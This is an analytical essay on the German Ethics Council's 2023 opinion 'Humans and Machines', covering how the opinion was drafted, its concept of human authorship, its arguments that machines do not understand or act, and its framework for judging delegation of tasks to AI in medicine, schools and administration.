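# The German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion "Humans and Machines" and its treatment of AI risk

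## Who wrote the opinion, and what was it meant to answer?

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent body of experts that advises the German parliament, the government and the public on ethical questions. On 20 March 2023 it published the opinion "Mensch und Maschine – Herausforderungen durch Künstliche Intelligenz" ("Humans and Machines – Challenges of Artificial Intelligence"). The opinion examines what happens to people when machines take over tasks that only people used to do. The Council judges this delegation by whether it expands or diminishes human authorship, which roughly means a person's capacity to act for reasons and to answer for what they do.

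The opinion came out less than four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and six days after the company released GPT-4, a much more capable model. In those weeks, the specialist debate over whether AI might one day endanger humanity as a whole reached the newspapers. Whether the Council took that debate into account depends partly on its philosophy, but also on what the law lets it do, what parliament had asked for, whom it heard, and when it stopped writing.

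### The Council and its mandate

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, passed the Ethics Council Act in April 2007, and it took effect on 1 August. Section 1 of the English text establishes an "independent council of experts" (German Ethics Council, 2007). The council first met on 11 April 2008 and replaced a National Ethics Council that the federal government had created in 2001.

*Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2009), a self-description by the German Ethics Council, sets out the Council's mandate. The Council follows the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that arise from research and development, and the probable consequences for individuals and society, "in particular" in the life sciences and their application to human beings. AI is not a life science, but the words "in particular" allow the Council to consider it. The Council came to the subject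 through medicine, and it presents the 2023 opinion as a continuation of two earlier ones, on big data and health (2017) and on robotics in care.

The Council has 26 seats. Its members represent scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, economic and legal concerns. The President of the Bundestag appoints them for four years, half on the proposal of the Bundestag and half on that of the government, and may reappoint them once. Members of federal or state legislatures or governments may not join. The seats are not always full. The Council had 24 members after the appointments of April 2020, according to the German Ethics Council's *President of German parliament Wolfgang Schäuble appoints members* (2020), and this group made up most of the Council that wrote the opinion.

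The list of members at the back of the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) includes lawyers, theologians, physicians, natural scientists and philosophers, but no computer scientist. When Aldo Faisal joined the Council in 2024, he introduced himself in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2024) as the first computer scientist and engineer appointed to it. The Council of 2023 therefore relied on people outside it for much of its technical knowledge.

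The Council's opinions are not binding, so politicians decide what to do with its recommendations. Its tasks are to inform the public, encourage debate, and draw up opinions and recommendations for political and legislative action. It can choose its own topics, and the Bundestag or the government can also commission an opinion. Bärbel Bas, then President of the Bundestag, described how this work helps members of parliament in a speech that the German Ethics Council (2024) quotes in a press release: "You point out developments that must not be overlooked." The remark shows what parliament expects of the Council, but it is weak evidence of influence on legislation because Bas was congratulating a newly elected chair.

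### From the request to publication

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, asked the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) for an opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. The Bundestag had already set up two Enquete commissions, temporary bodies in which members of parliament and outside experts study a subject together, one on AI and one on vocational training in a digital working world. According to the Council's paraphrase of the request, on page 79 of the German text, the opinion was meant to supplement the commissions' work by giving the political and social debate about AI a fundamental grounding across several disciplines. As paraphrased, the request did not call for a list or ranking of dangers, which helps explain the opinion's long philosophical chapters.

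Working groups lead the drafting of the Council's opinions. In its press release on the day of publication, the German Ethics Council (2023) names Judith Simon as chair of the group on humans and machines and Julian Nida-Rümelin as vice-chair. Both are philosophers. Simon works on ethical, epistemological and political questions of digital technology. Nida-Rümelin was also a deputy chair of the whole Council. He had co-written a book on "digital humanism" in 2018, and the opinion's bibliography lists nine works that he wrote alone or with others. Carl Friedrich Gethmann stayed in the group as an external member after his term on the Council ended in February 2021.

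Another member, Armin Grunwald, is professor of the philosophy and ethics of technology in Karlsruhe, and at the time he also headed the office that carries out technology assessment for the Bundestag. He was appointed the week before the group's public hearing on 25 February 2021, which was his first session.

Simon moderated the online hearing. Four scientists testified for fifteen to twenty minutes each before a discussion with the members. The first was Ulrike von Luxburg, who works on the theory of machine learning in Tübingen. In the transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), von Luxburg explains machine learning with an example. Someone defines a task, such as recognising skin cancer, and supplies images that a doctor has sorted into healthy and diseased. An algorithm then searches a large space of mathematical functions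 for one that sorts those images correctly. Von Luxburg considered this to be optimisation and statistics, with nothing mysterious about it.

The members had told von Luxburg beforehand that they wanted to hear about strong AI, by which the Council means a machine with mental states, insight and emotions. Von Luxburg answered, "I see no intelligence far and wide" (translated), and urged them to concentrate on immediate problems rather than on what might or might not happen some day. Von Luxburg then discussed bias and fairness, both of which later became prominent in the opinion. Von Luxburg also raised the dangers of autonomous weapons and surveillance, and said that machine learning, unlike nuclear technology or biotechnology, needs no big laboratory, since anyone with a computer science degree can in principle use it. That is true of machine learning in general, but much less so of training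 the most capable models, which takes computing power that few companies have.

The other three witnesses went in different directions, to judge by their abstracts in the Deutscher Ethikrat's programme for the day:

- Matthias Bethge, also from Tübingen, argued that industrial automation had forced people to adapt to machines, and that machines which learn could reverse this.
- Tanja Schultz of the University of Bremen warned that global technology companies use the interfaces between people and machines mainly to collect personal data, and called for publicly funded research as a counterweight.
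- Stefan Remy, a neurobiologist from Magdeburg, dealt with brain implants. Remy doubted that developers would soon reach the goals they advertise, but thought that interventions in autobiographical memory could change a personality for good.

The programme also lists the four points on which the Council wanted to question the witnesses: the differences between humans and machines, their common ground and interfaces, the role of different concepts of intelligence, and the ethical challenges in particular fields of research and practice. The last point was broad enough to cover almost anything, but none of the four witnesses' abstracts raised the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems.

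The Council later took more specialised advice. Inge Molenaar and Ute Schmid spoke about AI in schools at a second hearing, which was not public, and Matthias May explained the use of algorithms in medical diagnosis. Schmid and two legal scholars, Wolfgang Schulz and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, helped with the passages on computing and law.

Little is on record about how the Council adopted the text. The German Ethics Council says on its website that members who disagree during drafting may state their view in the opinion. The table of contents of "Humans and Machines" lists no dissenting statement, and the acknowledgements don't mention a vote. This suggests broad agreement but doesn't prove unanimity, because members may have had doubts they chose not to publish.

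Alena Buyx, a professor of medical ethics who chaired the Council, presented the opinion to the press. Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, began with ChatGPT but immediately added that people had long been living with algorithms that help to diagnose cancer, practise English vocabulary with pupils, decide who receives certain social benefits and influence behaviour on social media. The opinion has the same emphasis throughout. In the introduction, the Council describes the debates about ChatGPT as one more sign that a fundamental look at humans and machines is necessary (p. 78). Most of the examples around this passage are tools for analysing data, making forecasts or supporting decisions.

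The bibliography shows fairly precisely when the opinion was written. It includes a newspaper article on ChatGPT from 9 January 2023, and many of its web pages were last accessed in January and February. The latest access date is 10 March, four days before GPT-4 appeared and ten days before publication. Some editing therefore continued almost until publication, but the argument predates GPT-4, and most of the two and a half years' work probably predates ChatGPT as well. It would be unfair to criticize the opinion for saying little about GPT-4, though it could be fair to criticize it for neglecting ideas that were already in circulation in 2021 or 2022.

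### What the opinion contains

The published German edition has 402 pages. Lower figures, such as the 300 pages Buyx mentioned to the press, match the length of the main text alone, which runs from page 78 to page 380, between a long summary and the bibliography. The only translation, the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), covers the summary and recommendations. The Council says on its web page that a full translation will follow "in due course".

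The Council's "basic question and yardstick" (p. 79, translated) is whether delegating activities to machines, even to the point of replacing people, expands or diminishes the conditions for responsible action and human authorship. The opinion's three parts follow from this question. Part I covers the history and technology of AI, then the concepts of intelligence, reason, action and responsibility, and then how people and technology shape each other. In Part II the Council applies the yardstick to medicine, school education, public communication and opinion-forming, and public administration, and makes recommendations for each. It chose these four as examples because it judged that AI had already brought especially far-reaching changes there or might soon do so. Military use and the labour market have no chapter of their own.

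In Part III the Council collects ten themes that recur across the four fields, each again with a recommendation:

1. the expansion and diminution of people's options for action
2. the production of knowledge with AI, and the handling of its predictions
3. the danger that statistics about a group displace the individual case
4. the effect on human skills, including their loss
5. privacy and autonomy against surveillance, and against the self-censorship that surveillance brings
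6. control over one's data, and the use of data for the common good
7. critical infrastructure, dependence and resilience
8. path dependence (early choices that are hard to undo), the reuse of technology for new purposes, and misuse
9. bias and discrimination
10. transparency, control and responsibility

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Three terms used in the rest of the discussion come from a different debate and are not part of the Council's own scheme. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term included GPT-4 in March 2023, but it excludes a program that only reads mammograms, however well it reads them. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. It is one of several possible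 routes to catastrophe, since a person in full control of a powerful model could also use it to do enormous harm.

The German Ethics Council's summary distinguishes narrow AI, which simulates human capacities in one domain to carry out specific tasks, from broad AI, which extends across domains, and sets both apart from strong AI. Of these categories, frontier models come closest to broad AI. The definition of frontier AI does not depend on whether a model has mental states. Neither does the definition of loss of control, because people could fail to stop a machine that understands nothing.

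One reason to ask the German Ethics Council about large-scale dangers from AI is its mandate, which covers the probable consequences of research for society as a whole and not just for patients or users. The Council also had some experience with such dangers. In 2014 it published an opinion on biosecurity, about life sciences research that others could misuse to cause mass harm, and "Humans and Machines" lists that opinion in its bibliography. The question became hard to avoid two days after "Humans and Machines" was published, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. However, the Council chose its subjects by looking for fields in which AI was already changing people's lives or soon would, and a danger from systems that nobody has yet built doesn't obviously fit that criterion.

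## What is human authorship, and why does the Council deny it to machines?

The Council's yardstick depends on its account of authorship, which takes up most of chapter 3 (pp. 123–163) and holds that people, but not machines, can be authors. The Council reaches this conclusion in several steps, some much better supported than others.

### From intelligence to reason

Psychologists infer intelligence from how people do on tests, and they score each person against the rest of the population, whose average is 100 by definition. Scores on the parts of the widely used Wechsler test all correlate with one another, at 0.45 on average, and a single general factor explains about 40 per cent of the differences in performance (p. 126). But it remains an open question whether intelligence is one ability or several, because the statistical answer depends on the model researchers assume beforehand.

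It is not obvious what such a concept could mean for a machine. The Council grants that a computer can store far more than a person, but a computer takes in whatever its design prescribes, while people sort what they remember by its meaning in context (Deutscher Ethikrat, p. 129). The Council therefore advises readers to treat the word "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" as a metaphor. At the press conference, Nida-Rümelin explained that the opinion always capitalises the German adjective in "Künstliche Intelligenz" to mark the expression as merely a proper name.

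Reason is an older and wider concept than intelligence. The Council uses it to mean the capacity to find one's way in the world, to act responsibly and to give one's life a coherent structure. Intelligence is necessary for this but not sufficient. AI most closely resembles theoretical reason, which aims at true judgements, because both process information, learn, draw conclusions and follow rules. But in the Council's view, AI systems, "at least" those available so far (pp. 130–131, translated), do not understand meaning, do not refer to a reality outside language, and lack intentionality. Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something, as a thought about Manhattan is about Manhattan.

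Practical reason aims at right and responsible action, kept up over a long time, so that a person's life as a whole goes well. The Council names eight abilities that it requires (pp. 131–133):

1. understanding moral language, both words for goods and attitudes and words such as "right" and "wrong"
2. telling morally relevant differences apart, and feeling empathy
3. weighing goods and values that conflict
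4. handling rules reflectively, which includes developing them further where necessary
5. grasping complicated situations intuitively, often under pressure of time
6. judgement, in the sense of choosing between options and recognising what type of action a particular case belongs to
7. justifying one's moral judgements and conduct to others, from a standpoint beyond one's own interests
8. controlling feelings and impulses, so that a judgement leads to action

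The fourth ability best shows what the Council thinks a computer program cannot do. An algorithmic procedure fixes the relation between rule and case in advance, whereas in what the Council calls a heuristic procedure, the case helps to settle what the rule means (p. 132). A judge deciding whether an old statute covers a new kind of conduct has to do more than look up the answer, because the decision also changes how people will understand the statute from then on.

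The list is not meant to be complete, and the Council admits that AI systems may share some of these abilities, most likely the ability to follow rules. It replies that the abilities are not separate parts, but depend on and affect one another and belong to a human nature in which body and soul form a unity. This is a fair answer to anyone who hopes to build practical reason by adding the eight abilities one at a time, but it also makes the list hard to use as a test. The Council gives no threshold for any of the abilities, although people have them in very different degrees and infants have hardly any. Later it says that the capacity to give and take reasons characterises human beings "as a species" (p. 161, translated). That covers infants, but it leaves unclear whether the test is having the abilities or belonging to the species.

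### Action, authorship and responsibility

The Council counts something as an action only if a person does it purposefully, intends and controls it, and thereby changes the world (p. 135). Deliberately failing to help someone is an action, but a sneeze is not, even though it may also change the world. The definition excludes plants and animals, with possible exceptions such as primates and crows. It also excludes machines, which can cause changes and cope flexibly with difficult tasks but, in the Council's view, do not do so intentionally.

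The Council writes that if one assumes machines have no intentions, one cannot ascribe actions to them in the narrow sense. That is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption. The Council adds, as a practical consideration, that reserving the word "action" for human beings avoids inflating the number of actors and keeps conceptual boundaries clear (pp. 137–138). This is a decent reason for choosing a vocabulary, but it doesn't show that machines lack intentions. The Council's arguments for that claim, which concern consciousness, meaning and the body, come later.

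Authorship (Autorschaft) rests on action in the narrow sense. It refers to the experience of seeing oneself and others as the originators of certain events, which the Council considers universal among human beings. People who can originate actions can also guide them by their own principles, so the Council calls this capacity the basis of autonomy. Authorship doesn't require independence from everybody else. A person who obeys an authority or follows a tradition is still the author of what they do, provided that they can take a position towards it, by resisting or giving way (p. 138).

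The Council then moves from single actions to the authorship of a whole life, where it connects reason with freedom and responsibility (pp. 145–148). A practical reason is a consideration that counts in favor of doing something, whether or not the person wants to do it. People weigh such reasons and let themselves be guided by them. They also expect this of each other, as the British philosopher Peter Strawson observed of ordinary feelings such as resentment and gratitude. We resent an injury only if we think the person who caused it was free and of sound mind, and we put the resentment aside when we learn that they acted under coercion or out of mental illness or overwhelming fear. In the Council's opinion, the human form of life would cease to exist if people gave up such attitudes altogether and treated one another only as objects to be influenced.

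Responsibility has five parts in the Council's analysis: who is responsible, for what, towards whom, before which authority, and under which norm (pp. 141–142). Suppose a doctor follows a program's mistaken suggestion and a patient is harmed. The doctor is responsible for relying on the suggestion, towards the patient, before a court or their own conscience, under the norm that one should not harm others. The company that developed the program and the hospital that bought it are also responsible, each for something different. The Council calls this multi-actor responsibility, and worries that responsibility may be spread so thinly that nobody bears any.

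The scheme does not allow a program in the first position. The Council holds that moral responsibility requires the capacity to act, which only natural persons have. Nida-Rümelin told the press that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them. If machines could act purposefully and with control, the Council says, they too could bear responsibility, and people would have to grant them the status of persons (p. 143). The Council considers this inappropriate at present and for the developments it can foresee.

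### The case against behaviourism and functionalism

So far, the Council has mainly said what a machine would need to be an author. To show that machines lack it, the Council argues against two theories of mind under which they might have it.

Behaviourists explain the mind through outward behaviour. The logical behaviourists of the 1940s and 1950s held that being in pain is nothing more than being disposed to cry out, wince and so on. The Council sees the same idea behind the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine counts as thinking if people who question it cannot tell its answers from a human being's. The Council responds with an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. If pain were a pattern of behaviour, they could not be in pain, which is absurd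 (p. 152). The example refutes logical behaviourism, but few philosophers today would defend that position.

Functionalism is much harder to rebut, because it takes account of what goes on inside a system. It defines a mental state by its causal role (what produces it and what it produces), much as a doorstop is whatever keeps a door open. Very different materials, in principle even silicon, could therefore realise the same state. Putnam also helped to launch this theory, though he later distanced himself from it.

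The Council's first objection to functionalism comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. He argued that there is something it is like to be a bat that finds its way by echolocation, and that no description of what the bat's mental states do will tell a human being what it is like (pp. 154–155). Nagel accepted that mental states have functions, but denied that listing the functions tells us everything about the states. If he is right, functionalism is incomplete as a theory of experience, but his argument does not establish which beings have experiences. The example depends on experience being inaccessible from outside. If observers cannot infer from a machine's behaviour that it feels something, they cannot infer that it feels nothing either, so the Council needs some further ground for its confidence about machines.

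The Council cannot deny machines authorship on the ground that their behaviour is physically caused, given what it said about brains a few pages earlier. Some neuroscientists had found that the brain begins to prepare a movement before the person consciously decides to move, and had concluded that free will is an illusion. The Council answers that even if all mental processes are physically realised in the brain, this does not count against people acting for reasons, because talk of neurons and talk of reasons belong to two levels of language that do not conflict (pp. 148–149). A functionalist can say the same of a computer, with circuits at one level and reasons at the other.

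### The Chinese room

The Council then turns to John Searle's Chinese room argument, which it calls the most discussed argument in contemporary philosophy. Searle, an American philosopher, published it in 1980 against researchers at Yale who said their programs understood the sentences they responded to. In Searle's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives it, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English book of instructions for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the book, the person inside passes out answers good enough to pass the Turing test without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle concludes that no computer understands a language merely because it runs a program, since a computer has nothing that this person lacks.

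In the Council's version of the story (pp. 155–156), each question has a number, and the person has a stock of prepared answers and a table matching them to the numbers. The understanding lies with whoever drew up the table, who must have known Chinese. The Council concludes that software likewise follows rules of assignment that mean something only to the people who program and use it. The Council's English summary leaves out the table and describes precise instructions instead, which is closer to Searle's version.

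The change matters because a functionalist can agree with every word of the Council's version. Functionalists hold that understanding depends on inner workings, and a lookup table has almost none. The table is a good counterexample to behaviourism, but the Council had already dealt with that. A lookup table is also a poor comparison for language models. Nobody at OpenAI wrote down which answer belongs to which question. The model's strategies emerged in training, and the Council notes elsewhere that even expert staff cannot fully follow them. One could argue instead that the understanding lies with the millions of people who wrote the training texts, but the Council doesn't make that argument.

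Searle's original argument is harder to answer, though functionalists have been trying for more than forty years. Their best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, instructions and notes understands Chinese. Searle responded that the person could memorise the instructions and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand no Chinese. Functionalists answer that a person need not notice everything that goes on in them. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it most implausible that their activity added up to somebody who understands English, but they would be wrong. The example weakens the intuition Searle relied on, though it does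 not show that the room understands Chinese. The Council rejects the systems reply in half a sentence, stating that the room does not know Chinese either.

According to the robot reply, a program in a room understands nothing, but if it had cameras and limbs, its symbols would connect to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the person in the room as more symbols. In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle thought that such a copy would still lack the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. At this point the two sides more or less restate their positions on whether the right organisation is enough.

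Even if Searle is right, his argument supports less than most of the Council's members want. He argued that no computer understands anything *solely* by running a program. In the 1980 article he allowed that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, so he did not think that only humans or animals could have minds.

### Do language models understand what they write?

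The Council applies the argument to systems such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It says they lack any understanding of the words they receive and produce, because they operate only on the probability of word combinations (p. 120). It adds that even very good systems make some mistakes that suggest their performance cannot rest on a grasp of content (pp. 121–122).

Neither reason looks as strong in 2026 as it did in early 2023. Developers train a model to predict the next word, but how the trained model does so is a separate, empirical question, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability study by examining the processes inside the network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the field's findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that the models merely imitate linguistic patterns. Researchers have found internal structures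 that bring scattered information together and so can support something like understanding. The models differ from people, however, in using many dissimilar mechanisms side by side. Beckmann and Queloz add that such findings count against the imitation view only in combination with a theory of what understanding is.

The argument from mistakes has a similar weakness. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review studies in which models solved tasks that people had thought required humanlike cognition, and others in which they failed. The failures show how the cognition of models differs from that of people. Inferring from them that models have no understanding at all requires assuming that understanding always takes its human form.

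However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" over whether the models understand what they read and write. The strongest sceptical argument there does not depend on how models work internally. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. On this view, symbols must at some point connect with perception or with dealings in the physical or social world, so a model trained on text alone will never learn meaning, whatever its size. But the argument also suggests a remedy, which is to connect the symbols to the world, so it does not support the Council's claim that machines as such cannot understand.

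The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody can say what the models understand without first defining the term. It restricts the question to the meaning of words and sentences, using the theories of the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. A model might understand by one definition but not by another, so the Council's statement that a software system "understands nothing" (p. 156, translated) is more categorical than the evidence allows. The Council's conclusion about authorship could still hold without that claim. A model that understood every sentence it produced might still have no purposes of its own, and the interpretability findings do not show that it could take responsibility for what it wrote.

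### Reason with a body

Finally, the Council argues that human reason is embodied (pp. 156–161). It borrows a distinction from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty that German can express with two words. A Körper is a physical body, which a stone or a robot also has. A Leib is a living body that feels and moves, and a human being both has and is one. All perception, thought and relations with others start from the Leib. A child imitates, responds to and cooperates with the people around it before it can talk, and this is how it grows into a culture.

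This account makes several of the eight abilities easier to understand. If thinking and wanting are intertwined from the outset, as the philosopher John McDowell holds, then whoever really sees that somebody needs help is already inclined to give it, which explains how a moral insight gets a person to act. Much human knowledge is knowing how to do things, which nobody can fully convert into statements of fact. Remembering differs from retrieving a stored item because what comes to mind depends on a person's bodily state and on the people they are with. The Council infers that programmers can formalise human reason only to a limited extent.

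This is a persuasive description of human beings, but it has gaps as an argument about machines. The fact that human reason developed in living bodies shows how one kind of reason came about, and it would take a further argument to show that no other kind is possible. The point about formalisation is strongest against older AI, in which programmers tried to write down knowledge as explicit rules. It is weaker against systems that learn from examples, because nobody needs to write down the rules for them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had been raising the point against rule-based programs since the 1960s.

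The Council is also inconsistent about simulation. It writes in its English summary that embodiment makes it "not possible to simulate thinking per se". Yet it expects future software to simulate human abilities to a growing extent and in many cases to surpass them (p. 163), and it mentions a possibly perfect simulation of human cognition in its definition of strong AI. The claim that machines will never perform as people do is a risky forecast. The Council's account of authorship needs a different claim, that machines may perform as well as people or better without really thinking, which does not depend on how capable the machines become.

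### Digital humanism

The Council calls its position humanist, and much of it comes from Nida-Rümelin. In a footnote where chapter 3 introduces strong and weak AI, the Council cites two of his 2022 essays, one with "digital humanism" in its title. It cites 33 pages of his theory of practical reason (2020) for the concept of authorship, and the 2018 book on digital humanism for the idea, which it rejects, that the world is one comprehensive algorithm (pp. 116, 138 and 150).

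His own texts confirm the connection. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin calls the critique of both strong and weak AI the central argument of digital humanism, and places its logical and metaphysical side within his theory of reason. This goes further than Searle, who accepted weak AI, the view that computers are useful because they can simulate mental abilities. Nida-Rümelin's criticism of weak AI may also explain why the Council sometimes doubts that machines can even simulate thought. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe the English edition of their book (2022) as the groundwork of digital humanism. At the press conference, Nida-Rümelin summed up the chapter as opposing both the view that the human being is a very advanced machine and the view that AI is a kind of human being. He opened with a passage in which Ludwig Wittgenstein says that nothing one observes from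 outside could ever be an intention.

In an interview published by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, Nida-Rümelin says that no higher ethical principle relieves people of weighing reasons against each other. His colleague Klaus Staudacher adds that no machine will do so either, "at least as long as artificial intelligence is based on algorithms", and that authorship is tied to being a person. Staudacher's condition limits the claim to algorithm-based AI, so it doesn't cover every machine that people might build.

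The chapter draws on more than Nida-Rümelin's philosophy, however. The Council had already used the concept of authorship in its 2017 opinion on big data, which the same footnote cites. Its account of practical reason and its criticism of behaviourism draw on Franz-Josef Bormann, a theologian and Council member. The label also covers more than Nida-Rümelin's views. He calls himself the originator of the term, but bidt also traces the movement's international reach to a manifesto initiated in 2019 by computer scientists at the Vienna University of Technology. That manifesto is about the social and ethical duties of teaching and research.

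### The majority and the minority

The Council's members disclose in two footnotes that they did not agree on how far their argument reaches. On page 121, they say that the systems discussed in the opinion lack genuine understanding, but that it "remained disputed" (translated) whether this holds in principle or only for current systems and those of the foreseeable future. Footnote 425, on page 334, gives more detail. It concerns the statement that human beings and machines differ in a normatively fundamental way. A majority of the Council takes this to mean a categorical difference that no technical progress can overcome. A minority takes it as a finding about current technology and, at most, that of the near future. The footnote doesn't identify the members on either side or give the size of each group.

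Both views appear in the wording of chapter 3. "Humans and Machines" says that AI systems lack understanding "at least" so far (pp. 130–131), and that granting them personhood would be inappropriate now and in the foreseeable future (p. 143). But it also says that the development of AI "reaches its limits" in the human body (p. 160, translated), and that the differences between human beings and machines are "categorical" (p. 163, translated). The press heard only the majority's view. Buyx asked whether machine intelligence could equal human intelligence and whether future machines could act with intention in the full sense, and her short answer to both was "no".

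If the majority is right, no machine could ever be an author. However well a machine performed, it would remain a tool, and the people behind it would remain responsible for it. Legislators would never have reason to consider rights or duties for machines. This position has the advantage of being stable, and companies could not escape liability by pointing to the sophistication of their products. Its disadvantage is that no observation, including progress in AI or the lack of it, could count for or against it, so it depends entirely on the philosophical arguments. These are not strong enough to support it. Searle's argument concerns the running of programs, Nagel's concerns the limits of functional description, and the argument from embodiment concerns the way human beings think.

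The minority's reading fits the evidence better, but it requires more of the Council. On this reading, the statement on page 143 about what would follow if machines could act describes a real possibility, which somebody has to keep under review. A machine that pursued its own purposes and could justify its conduct would give people reason to rethink responsibility and personhood. The Council does not say what evidence would be enough, or who should look for it. It had little need to in 2023, because both groups agreed that the systems then in use were not authors of anything and that people had to answer for them. (Whether a machine needs intentions to do harm is a different question.) The members could therefore agree on recommendations for hospitals, schools and public offices without settling their views on machines that did not yet exist.

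## How does the authorship test work in practice?

The Council holds that no program is an author, so it judges a program by looking at the people who use it, the people whose cases it processes, and the people who designed it or profit from it. Chapter 4 of the opinion sets out three terms for this: expanding, diminishing and replacing (pp. 164–186). The Council then applies them to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

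### Expanding, diminishing and replacing

Replacing concerns how much people hand over to a machine, which may be one simple task, a complex activity or a whole function. The Deutscher Ethikrat uses "replace" only when the machine does everything the person used to do (pp. 164–165). Expanding and diminishing describe how handing something over affects people's options, skills and capacity to act.

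The amount of work a person delegates to a machine doesn't determine the consequences, because the same small delegation can expand and diminish the person's abilities at different times. A program that searches X-rays for abnormalities takes over only a small part of a doctor's work. If it finds more than the doctor would have found alone, it expands what the doctor can do. But reading X-rays takes practice, and a doctor who leaves it to the program may lose the skill (p. 354).

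The scheme assumes that people and technology influence each other. The Council describes a joint evolution of the two and finds both technological determinism and social constructivism too simple (pp. 165–170). People plan a transport network for their own purposes, for example, but once it exists it influences where they live and where companies settle. Determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic, to which societies have to adapt, while constructivists hold that people make technology through many decisions and could have made it differently. There would be little point in judging a technology if the determinists were right, and no need to look for unplanned effects if people had it fully under control.

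### For whom?

When someone in a company or public office decides to hand a task to a machine, they are initially exercising authorship. For the Council, the main ethical question is how this affects other people, especially those about whom a decision must be made (p. 181). A bank that leaves lending decisions to software saves time and work, but the applicant becomes the object of a "decision" by a system that appears as if it were a subject (p. 171). If good software instead supports a loan officer, the officer could make a better-informed decision and explain it better. Asking whether AI expands authorship therefore requires specifying whose authorship is at stake.

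The Council thinks people easily overlook the losses. Suppliers advertise what their product can do, while the corresponding restriction often falls on somebody else and is hard to see (p. 178). Some restrictions come from the design, since users can choose only among the alternatives the designers provided (p. 171). The Council also wants assessments to consider people who are only indirectly affected, and companies in the background, such as software suppliers and data brokers, whose choices determine everyone else's options and risks (p. 338).

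For these reasons the Council refuses to say in general how much people should delegate. It calls this a central finding (p. 337) and repeats it for public administration (p. 330) and for the loss of skills (p. 355). A loss of human capacity can be worth accepting, for instance when doctors who rely on partly automated diagnosis make fewer mistakes. The balance may change twenty years later if nobody in the hospital can train young doctors to diagnose without the machine, or if the machine fails. Judith Simon, who led the working group, said at the press conference that the difficulty often lies in the details.

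The opinion is more permissive than Buyx's statement to the press that AI "must not replace the human being" (translated). Nida-Rümelin, a deputy chair of the Council, said on the same occasion that AI tools can replace teachers in limited areas such as vocabulary or arithmetic. The Council sets two outer limits. It rules out replacing people completely wherever the purpose of an activity requires a meeting between human beings (p. 347). It also objects when a technical improvement gradually, perhaps unnoticed, comes to replace moral competence and responsibility (p. 349). Every procedure must end with a visible person who has the power to decide and who can and must answer for the decision (p. 350). How far to go within these limits depends on the context, but the limits always apply.

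### Three ways in which authorship shrinks unintentionally

Replacing people takes a decision. The Council describes three other processes that can diminish authorship without anyone having wanted it (pp. 178–181).

When a technology works well, people organise their lives around it and come to depend on it, as an individual may depend on a car or the world economy on the internet. They then have to keep it running whether they still like it or not, and they become vulnerable to breakdowns and hackers. The Council holds that every transfer of responsibility to decision-support software creates some dependence of this kind.

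People face pressure to adapt to technology while it is working normally. Some of this is trivial, such as having to follow the instructions for a machine, but it is more serious that search engines filter what people see of the world and that private platforms structure political communication. The Council reports a fear that people will gradually come to think and act as software requires by getting used to its suggestions and default settings. It adds that data can hardly substantiate this fear, a considerable concession on such a prominent part of the argument.

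People lose options when a new way of doing things devalues or removes an old one. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have called this creative destruction, and the Council regards it as a normal part of change. But the people who benefit are often not the people who lose. Someone without a smartphone, for example, now finds it hard to take part in some areas of life. Habit also narrows people's options, because they stop being able to imagine alternatives. They may then say there is no other way, when earlier choices and long use have only made other ways inconvenient.

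Most of these examples apply to technology in general, including cars and smartphones. The Council's more specific point about AI concerns the effects of a system's recommendations.

### Automation bias and the point of no return

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, or more than a human judgement. The Council suspects that people see data and calculation as objective and human judgement as subjective (p. 185). It sees the greatest danger in decisions with grave consequences and outcomes that are hard to predict. Officials most want help with these decisions, and may unconsciously pass their responsibility to the software, treating it as a "quasi-actor".

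Software that only makes recommendations can end up settling most cases in a public office, even though officials still formally decide and no one has been careless (p. 302). Once the recommendations have proved reliable, following them becomes routine. An official who wants to depart from one has to investigate the case and give reasons, which takes longer than agreeing.

The distinction matters legally because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people against decisions based on automated processing alone. The Council asks whether the problem begins earlier, with software that only supports a decision (p. 301). It also makes the fair point that offices had rigid routines long before they had software. A good program may help break up those routines by showing officials that a case is more complicated than it looks.

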